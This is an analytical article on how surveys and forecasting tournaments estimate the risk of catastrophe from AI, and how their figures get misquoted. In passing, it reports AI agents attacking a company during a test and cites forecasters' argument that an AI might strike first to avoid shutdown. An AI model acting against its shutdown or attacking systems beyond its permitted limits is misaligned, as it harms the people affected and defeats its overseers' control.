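The critics' best evidence on wording is a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues themselves cite. Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI in different ways, and the answers differed by a factor of almost a million. Graduates who first saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates. People asked to fill in a percentage tend to write 1, 5 or 10, and may not consider an answer as low as one in ten thousand.

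Other parts of the survey were also sensitive to wording. When AI Impacts asked in which year machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, respondents gave a date 17 years away. When it instead asked how likely this was by particular years, their answers implied a date 34 years away. Respondents also expected the automation of all occupations about 70 years later than the automation of all tasks, though the two are nearly the same thing.

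Grace replies that the main finding holds across four versions of the question, with a median of 5 per cent for three of them and 10 for the other. Since each respondent received two of the four, she argues that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording. This is a good answer to the charge that AI Impacts got its number from a loaded question, but it doesn't address the point about example odds, because all four versions asked for a percentage and none showed respondents how small a risk can be.

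Grace and colleagues also argue that further reflection would be unlikely to lower researchers' estimates by a large factor, because their respondents are used to numbers and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. This is only partly convincing, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject, and the worry may have come first. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* adds that many AI experts, though skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. An advocate can take this to mean that the low estimates are uninformed, while an opponent can take it to mean that researchers in general, including the alarmed ones, have no special knowledge of the danger.

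The objection about funding has some basis, because AI Impacts is not a neutral polling company. Its website promotes a blog post called *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* beside the survey results, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Max Tegmark, who spread the "half of researchers" claim in TIME. A survey team with a point of view could in principle influence a result by choosing whom to invite, what to ask, or what to emphasise afterwards.

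There is little sign of the first here. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find who had published at the six venues, and Grace's earlier test with different logos on the invitations gave no sign that the sponsor's name mattered. As for the second, most of the questions date from 2016, and Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking result afterwards. AI Impacts also published the anonymised answers, so readers can recompute the figures.

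The critics' strongest evidence is in the presentation. The headings in the 2023 paper omit severe disempowerment, and the subtitle of the 2024 report describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But the abstract of the 2023 paper introduces the section on long-term effects with the 68.3 per cent who expect more good than bad, which a group trying to frighten people would be unlikely to do.

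Non-response is the more serious objection, since 85 per cent of the researchers who could have answered did not. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who did respond. Lilly acknowledged that the team had taken steps to reduce the problem.

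The survey figures alone can't rule out non-response bias. In the 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad effect at least a 10 per cent chance. The share among everyone invited would be 6 per cent if none of the non-respondents held this view, and 91 per cent if all of them did. For the true share to be 25 per cent, about 23 per cent of non-respondents would have to hold it, which would be a large but not absurd difference between the two groups.

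Much therefore depends on whether worried people were more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague, so that recipients could not easily tell that the survey would ask about extinction. In a pilot, they offered one group 50 dollars, or the same amount for charity. That group responded at a substantially higher rate than a group without the offer, so they extended the offer to everyone. Payment should help because it attracts people who want the money as well as people who want to voice a concern. The team then looked for signs that respondents differed from non-respondents, and found nothing that would change the results much. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

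Such checks can compare only what the team knew about both respondents and non-respondents, and nobody knew how worried the non-respondents were. Grouping the answers by how much respondents had already thought about the subject gives more relevant evidence. The median among those who had thought little about it was also 5 per cent, so the headline result does not depend on the high estimates of people with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Removing those people would lower the mean and the threshold shares but leave the median, the most quoted number, at 5 per cent.

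The check misses researchers who have thought about AI risk, consider it nonsense and delete any email about the future of AI, because they belong neither with those who had thought little about it nor with the alarmed. If there are many such people, the true median could be well below 5 per cent. The vague invitation made them less likely to recognise what the survey was about, but anyone who already knew AI Impacts by name would still have known.

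### From 5 to 10 per cent

Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question doubled from 5 per cent in the October 2023 survey to 10 per cent in the December 2024 survey. The mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. A speaker can therefore use the same answers to say that AI researchers' estimate of the risk has doubled or that it has risen by about 2 percentage points.

The median jumped because people favour round numbers. In the invented survey of ten experts, when two people moved from 5 to 10 per cent, the median doubled but the mean rose by only one percentage point.

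The real data look much like this. In 2023, between 44 and 48 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, averaged across the three extinction questions and weighted by the number of people who answered each. In 2024, 51 per cent did. That rise of three to seven percentage points was enough to double the median.

Some of the rise is probably real. The mean across the three questions rose from about 16.6 to 18.2 per cent, which is more than a few people moving from 5 to 10 would produce. Chance in the selection of respondents would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in thirty, assuming that the answers were as spread out in 2024 as in 2023 and that AI Impacts divided the three questions among respondents in the same proportions both times. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for the general question had hardly changed, from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent, and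 the mean for the question about control had fallen slightly.

Some of the difference between the two surveys may also come from who responded rather than from people changing their minds. The 2024 survey went to people who had published in 2023, and 10 per cent of them responded, compared with 15 per cent in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts removed 472 of the 2,052 replies because it had invited those people by mistake, so the comparison is fair only if the 2023 figures are equally free of such replies. According to Portfolio, its researchers also think the survey under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the six venues. If their views differ from those of other respondents, their shrinking share would shift the results from year to year.

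Respondents as a group gave the worst outcomes a higher probability in 2024 than in 2023, but their other answers were mixed on whether researchers had become more alarmed. The share who wanted AI progress to be much slower rose from 5 to 9 per cent. But the total share who wanted it slower barely changed, from 35 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in 2024, when another 34 per cent wanted it faster. The share concerned about false information fell from 86 to 83 per cent, and the share concerned about the manipulation of public opinion fell from 79 to 77.

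This is awkward for advocates of regulation, because the answers about speed don't show the growth in support for intervention that the doubled median suggests. Opponents who had been quoting the 5 per cent median as the typical researcher's view must now explain why they prefer the older survey, when the newer one used the same wording and produced a median of 10 per cent.

The 2023 slogan "Half of AI researchers give at least a 10 per cent chance" was a poor description of the 2022 survey, where it applied to only one question. With the 51 per cent figure, by December 2024 it was a fair description of all the respondents to the three extinction questions, provided the speaker replaces "extinction" with the full event and "researchers" with "researchers who responded". "A majority" is also true but less safe, because with 1,489 answers the margin of sampling error is about 2.5 percentage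 points, and the true share among people who would answer such a survey could be slightly below half.

A speaker who wants a bigger increase can find one by comparing answers to different questions. On the five-way question in 2023, 10 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad effect a chance of at least 25 per cent. On the questions in 2024 that asked about one outcome alone, 26 per cent gave at least that chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. Comparing these figures makes the share appear to have grown by a factor of two and a half in a little over a year, but the five-way question had already produced lower answers than the single-outcome questions in 2023.

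The data were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. In July 2025 AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked fellow forum users for surveys from 2024 or 2025. AI Impacts had by then held such data for seven months. For more than a year, anyone who quoted the 2023 survey's 5 per cent median was using the latest published result, although AI Impacts had already collected newer answers.

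According to Portfolio, the delay does not make the survey less significant. That is fair for its own argument, because old answers show that researchers' fears predate the alarms of September 2026. But the same answers are poor evidence of what researchers thought that month. The respondents answered before OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and before the heads of two AI companies called for a slower pace in September. Smartmania describes both events in the article that quotes the survey. Someone who writes in autumn 2026 that researchers "now" put the risk at 10 per cent is reporting a view from December 2024, and the researchers' current estimate could be higher or lower.

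The one newer poll of researchers can't fill the gap. Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. It found that 9.7 per cent expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term effect on humanity and 48.5 per cent expected a good one. The 9.7 per cent isn't comparable with AI Impacts' median of 10 per cent, though the figures are close, because it is the share of respondents who expect a disaster (about ten people), while the median is the probability that the middle respondent gives to one. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent would normally expect things to turn out well, and so would have chosen a different answer in the Cybernews survey.

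## Superforecasters, specialists and expert panels

A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much estimates of AI risk can depend on who is asked. AI specialists answered the same questions as superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, after the two groups had argued with each other for months. The superforecasters' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, while the specialists' was 3 per cent. AI Impacts surveys only machine-learning researchers, so its results can't show how other groups would answer.

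### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest specialised in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, sought people who had studied such dangers, "formally or informally", and could spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

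*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts about engineered diseases, describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and everyone forecast individually again after a second debate.

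Forecasting contests ordinarily reward whoever turns out to be right, which doesn't work when the question is whether humanity will be extinct in 2100. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants forecasting dates after 2030 gave their own forecast and also guessed what the other superforecasters and specialists would say. The closer their guesses, the higher their score, a method known as reciprocal scoring. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments. There is some evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether that holds over 80 years.

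Ezra Karger, the tournament's lead author, told 80,000 Hours, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that his team asked separately about extinction and catastrophe. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the medians for disasters caused by AI:

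| Event | By | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The two figures usually cited for the probability of extinction by 2100 are 3 per cent, the median of only 29 specialists' answers, and 0.38 per cent, from 88 superforecasters. Either is correct if the speaker names the group. The size of the disagreement also depends on the date, because the specialists' probability is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 but 200 times theirs for 2030.

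Neither figure is directly comparable with AI Impacts' median of 5 per cent, because its question to machine-learning researchers also covered severe disempowerment and set no date. In the tournament, a future in which AI systems ran the world and a million powerless people survived would not have counted as extinction. It would have counted as a catastrophe only if at least a tenth of humanity had died within five years.

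### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong. As support, they note that people who strongly believed in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

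The format may have contributed. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled that teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers spread the debate over too many questions. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he also says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a fraction of the participants. If the same was true of the rest, the 3 per cent estimate attributed to "AI experts" came from people without that expertise.

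Forecasters with low estimates wrote that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little from hunting them down. Those with high estimates replied that an AI system might attack first to avoid being switched off, and that it would need to succeed only once. The argument about remote places is mainly a reason to expect survivors, and is much weaker evidence against a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

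Participants also disagreed about how soon powerful AI would arrive, but this explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI specialists' rose from 2 to 6 per cent, still six times as high. The starting figures are lower than in the table because only some participants answered the later survey. The earlier and later figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it.

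The other likely explanation is who took part. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, who quotes its full report, about 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers. Another commenter points out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The superforecasters are not a random sample either. Hadshar describes them as a relatively small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

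The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the "concerned" participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the "skeptical" ones, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Citing the 20 per cent as the view of AI specialists in general is an error, because the institute chose these specialists for being worried.

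### Which group has been more accurate

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, a small gap that could easily be due to chance.

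However, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did. The institute looked at the probabilities each group had given to the results of three tests of language models and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On average, the specialists had given these results a probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent.

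The climate questions are a reason to doubt that the specialists' 3 per cent deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38, as an advocate of regulation might conclude. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 3.50 dollars per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected 4.50, but the actual price was 7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the specialists' error was larger. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore reflect a general optimism about their own field rather than special insight into AI.

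The check gives opponents of regulation little support either. Superforecasters earned their name on questions about events up to two years away, and here they did no better than the specialists. Extending past trends produced more accurate forecasts than the typical participant in either group did. Most importantly, the institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimate of the long-term risks, so the results don't show whose estimate to believe. The next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the specialists 9 per cent.

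### Who quotes which figure

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that forecasters in the tournament "estimated roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century". The Australian news site IDM (2026) repeated this in a story about their study, saying that the tournament had put the chance "near 3 per cent". Both wrongly credit the figure to the tournament's forecasters as a whole. It came from the AI specialists, and neither sentence mentions the superforecasters, who outnumbered them three to one on this question.

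This is hard to call selective citation, because Saeri and colleagues use the figure as an example of a risk that is grave but that people have judged relatively unlikely, and 0.38 per cent would have made that point better. But IDM's readers learn only that a forecasting tournament found a 3 per cent chance of extinction, not that the forecasters with the proven record gave about an eighth of that.

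*The Economics of p(doom)* includes the lower figure, a 0.38 per cent risk, in one of its illustrative scenarios, which is labelled "Superforecasters" and named "Nothing Ever Changes". The number and attribution are correct, but the name is misleading about superforecasters' views. According to Astral Codex Ten, they also thought artificial general intelligence was fairly likely to exist by 2100. They mainly doubted that it would kill nearly everyone.

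People who cite the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent to argue that AI risk deserves little attention leave out how the same forecasters would allocate resources. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars and 100 new researchers among efforts to prevent different existential risks, superforecasters, like specialists, gave AI the largest share of both. Superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second only when the survey after the tournament asked them to imagine starting from nothing with 50 billion dollars. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at present. Although 0.38 per cent is low by the standards of the AI debate, it was the largest extinction risk on the list, and the superforecasters put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.074 per cent.

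### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute launched a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, a broader group than the tournament's AI specialists. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a round of questions about harm, which panel members answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

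In one question, respondents estimated the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does at least 100 billion dollars of damage. The median was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. In another, on a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters. The Greek news site Insider.gr, drawing on a Bloomberg article, gives the experts' medians as 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100, and the superforecasters' as 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 per cent for the same years.

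Depending on the event cited, a speaker can truthfully say that superforecasters are more worried about AI than experts are, or that they are less than half as worried. Both claims can be true because the events differ so much in size. A single bad cyberattack or power grid failure within 24 years would be enough for the smaller event, and forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the likely cause. The larger event requires about 800 million deaths within five years, which may never have happened from any cause. Astral Codex Ten noticed that the groups in the tournament agreed where there was plenty of past data and disagreed about unprecedented events. Superforecasters who start from how often such things have happened would naturally rate an industrial-scale accident as likely and the death of a tenth of humanity as very unlikely.

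Their answers for 2050 fit this explanation. The experts gave the larger event about one-thirtieth of the probability they gave the smaller one, and the superforecasters gave it about one-eightieth. The comparison is rough, since a group's medians don't have to behave like one person's beliefs. With only about 60 superforecasters, the small gap between 62 and 70 per cent could also be partly chance.

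Insider.gr's article is a good example of citing both groups. It gives the event, the dates and the median for each. It calls the superforecasters' lower figures a dose of optimism, but adds that a one in 1,000 chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity in the next four years is far from reassuring.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) contrasts Dario Amodei's estimate of a "25% chance of human extinction" with the experts' estimates of 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. It leaves out the superforecasters' figures, which would have made the contrast greater. The estimates are also for different events. The experts were estimating the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, which is broader than extinction. In the interview remark quoted earlier, Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 per cent for things going catastrophically wrong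 for civilisation, which is broader still. If the 25 per cent is the top of that range, the institute narrowed the event he described and made him sound more alarmed than he was.

That post introduced a dashboard on which AI models forecast the same kinds of disaster. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) repeats the dashboard's figures "for what it's worth". The models gave AI less than a 0.5 per cent chance of killing around a billion people by 2030, and less than a 5 per cent chance by 2050.

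### Fast progress, slow progress and a question the institute misreported

The panel also estimated the risk of the larger catastrophe under two assumptions about the speed of AI development. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians, with the figures from Insider.gr in the middle:

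| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute says that rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, while Insider.gr says that rapid progress roughly doubles it. Both figures are correct for 2100. The institute compares rapid progress with slow progress (10 against 2), and Insider.gr compares it with the forecast that made no assumption about the pace of progress (10 against 5).

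An advocate of slowing AI down who quoted the fivefold difference as the benefit of a slowdown would be claiming more than the forecasts support. Forecasters had to assume that AI was less capable in 2030, but not that a law had held it back. Some may have imagined that powerful AI proved hard to build, which would make the world safer for reasons that legislation can't reproduce. Still, the institute reports that forecasters with both high and low estimates thought faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves society and policy less time to adapt, and a deliberate slowdown would also provide that time.

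The panel's best-known figure for the rapid scenario doesn't show how likely that scenario is. When the institute published its first results in 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. A reader pointed out on a forum that the institute had instead asked what percentage of panel members would say, in December 2030, that each scenario came closest to what had happened.

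The reader objected that a scenario can be the closest match without coming true, so even a correct probability that rapid progress will be the closest match is not the chance that it will happen as described. The reader also objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that she will win the election. Similarly, an expert who was almost certain that rapid progress would not happen might still expect a fifth of the panel to think that it had.

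The institute accepted the criticism, and the report now says that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The error matters for catastrophe figures because writers may multiply the 10 per cent risk under rapid progress by 23 per cent as part of an overall estimate, which treats a share of votes as a probability.

### What the low forecasts take for granted

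One argument for low estimates in the 2022 tournament was that governments would regulate AI in a way that reduced the risk. Another was that people would see the danger of putting AI in charge of critical systems and wouldn't do it. In 2026, some panel members doubted that a disaster would reach a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier, smaller disasters to lead to protective rules. The median expert and the median superforecaster also gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

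A low forecast that assumes governments will regulate AI is a poor argument against regulation. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader commenting on an article by Hanania calls it invalid to infer from forecasters' lack of worry that governments shouldn't regulate, since the forecasters may be predicting that governments will. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent depends on this. An opponent of regulation would need an estimate that assumes no new laws, but the tournament did not ask for separate estimates with and without them, and the panel's two scenarios were about the speed of AI progress.

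In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), Arvind Narayanan and a co-author argue that forecasting is useful in general but that no validated method supports estimates of extinction from AI, whichever group makes them. Narayanan advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable.

### A catastrophe that need not kill anyone

In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published much higher numbers from a study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. For the study, 272 experts, including AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists, rated 24 risks from AI. The team ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own.

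The experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average, 21.5 per cent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. The institute's experts, asked a few months later, gave a median probability of 0.3 per cent for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2030. The 21.5 per cent figure is about 70 times as high, but a news story could describe both as experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

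Most of the difference probably comes from the definition of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues count any outcome that causes more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that cost 150 billion dollars and killed nobody would therefore be a catastrophe in their study, but would fall far short of the institute's definition. The institute uses the same 100 billion dollar figure in its question about the smaller event, which it calls "major harm".

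| Who estimated | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 experts, mean | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Institute's experts, median | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage from an AI-driven event | 2050 | 62% |
| Institute's experts, median | Over a tenth of humanity dead within five years because of AI | 2030 | 0.3% |

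The institute's question about major harm allows a rough comparison. Its experts put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62 per cent and thought that, if it happened by then, there was a one in four chance of it happening by 2031. That implies a chance of about 16 per cent by 2031, which is much closer to 21.5 per cent than 0.3 per cent is, although the Delphi experts were judging only one of 24 risks.

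Some of the remaining difference may come from the intangible harms, which the institute's question leaves out. Saeri and colleagues also report means rather than medians, and they asked experts to assume that governments and organisations would take no additional measures against AI risks. When the experts assumed practical countermeasures, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, though all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. This comparison of the risk with and without action is one of the study's more useful results for a debate about regulation.

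The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its scale. An expert may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture, and harms on the same level may not be equally bad. The paper gives the example of a permanent dictatorship, which might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. It uses 10 per cent only as a reference point for comparing the risks, and warns that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below that figure. The 18 risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters more than once. For instance, help from an AI system in making a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

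Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by putting the odds at one in five that, within five years, AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that "could kill millions". This is wrong, first because the 21.5 per cent is the probability that dangerous capabilities lead to a catastrophic outcome, not that AI gains them. The figure also includes outcomes in which nobody dies, and the published averages don't show how much of it is for mass deaths. Axios gives the full definition, which includes a loss of 100 billion dollars, only several paragraphs later. IDM's story left out the superforecasters but handled the definition better. Its second sentence gives all three kinds of catastrophe, so readers know from the start that a financial loss would be enough.

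## The claim that only 3 per cent of AI researchers worry about extinction

The figures so far are estimates of how likely an AI disaster is. Writers who think extinction gets too much attention have begun to quote a smaller number, which measures researchers' priorities instead. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3 per cent of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Seven weeks later, a small website called Intelligibberish reported the result under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The survey doesn't support this stronger claim, because it asked researchers what worried them most, and a person can worry about an apocalypse while worrying more about something else.

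### One open question and fifty categories

A team at University College London (UCL) ran the survey in summer 2024. The survey's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists concerns about disinformation, data use and cybercrime among its main insights, but not the 3 per cent figure.

That figure comes from the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" There were no answer options. People typed whatever they liked, and 3,718 of the 4,260 respondents wrote something. The team then sorted the answers into 50 categories, allowing up to three for a single answer. Existential risk was the sixteenth most common. This table shows the four largest categories, those closest to a loss of human control, and the people with no worries:

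| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control (keeping AI to human aims) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people mentioned existential risk when the team asked for their greatest worry. Respondents typed their own answers rather than ranking a list. The 3 per cent figure is close to the share who would put existential risk first, but it could also include someone who wrote "job losses, and maybe extinction".

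The boundaries between the categories matter more. The team filed the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety, not existential risk. Between 4 and 8.4 per cent of answers fell under existential risk, alignment or disempowerment, depending on how much those categories overlapped. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. She also notes that few people who feared misuse described a specific case, so some of them may have had mass deaths in mind.

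But worrying about control does not necessarily mean worrying about extinction, and anyone who merges these categories should merge the others too. Nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned some form of misuse or careless use. However one groups the answers, few researchers named a loss of control over AI as their greatest worry.

### Why one person can truthfully give both answers

A researcher can truthfully give a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and still be among the 97 per cent in the UCL survey who did not name extinction. The UCL team asked what one thing worried respondents most, and she might answer disinformation because she is sure it will damage elections every year.

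A researcher answering the AI Impacts question estimates how likely one event is, while a researcher answering the UCL question chooses what worries her most. That choice may depend not only on probability but also on how soon the harm would come, how bad it would be, whether it would affect people she knows, and whether she could do anything about it. A homeowner who puts the chance of a serious fire at 1 per cent may still say that the leaking roof worries her most, but it would be wrong to report that she isn't worried about fire.

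For the same reason, the 3 per cent figure doesn't limit how high researchers' probability estimates could be. If 100 researchers all put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent and three of them named extinction as their greatest worry, the "only 3 per cent" headline would be accurate, and so would "every researcher sees at least a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe".

The researcher's two answers may be consistent. A critic could object that if she means her 5 per cent, extinction should worry her more, because even a 5 per cent chance of losing everyone outweighs almost any harm from disinformation. But part of her 5 per cent may be for disempowerment that kills nobody, or for a disaster centuries away. Most people also don't rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm.

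The objection is stronger against people with high estimates. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 26 per cent of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 25 per cent chance. In the UCL survey a few months earlier, at most 12 per cent of answers named anything close to that as the greatest worry, even counting the vague categories "safety" and "advanced AI". Differences in sampling may explain part of the gap, but it still suggests that many researchers who give such high estimates in surveys do not usually have the danger on their minds. Opponents of regulation can fairly make this argument, which is better than the headline's.

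The UCL survey shows why a small share of answers to the open question doesn't mean that few people worry. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 77 per cent of respondents were concerned about misinformation when given a list of possible concerns, but only 8.8 per cent mentioned it in answer to the open question. The headline's reasoning would wrongly suggest that only 9 per cent of AI researchers worry about misinformation.

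People can worry about catastrophe from AI without considering it the main danger. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, Playtech reports, most respondents saw the main dangers in how people use AI. Yet 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible. In the survey of 111 experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That figure doesn't show what worries these experts most, just as the 3 per cent figure doesn't show how many researchers worry about extinction at all.

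Asking for a probability of extinction can instead suggest the danger to respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to take part. He argued in Scientific American that AI Impacts' wording promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The UCL question suggests no particular danger, but a researcher who would answer "10 per cent" if asked about extinction may not think to mention it.

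### Who answered, and a rival's criticism

The UCL team invited people who had posted papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work, often before a journal has reviewed it. O'Donovan and colleagues give the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
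| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the question about their greatest worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

Grace compares the UCL survey with her own in her defence of AI Impacts' methods, so her assessment is a rival's. She writes that the UCL survey was 53 per cent larger but appeared worse in most relevant ways. Its response rate was 4 per cent, against 15 per cent for hers. She adds that it did not seem to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and that the UCL researchers chose whom to invite in a way that was not transparent and apparently excluded 20 per cent of the completed questionnaires.

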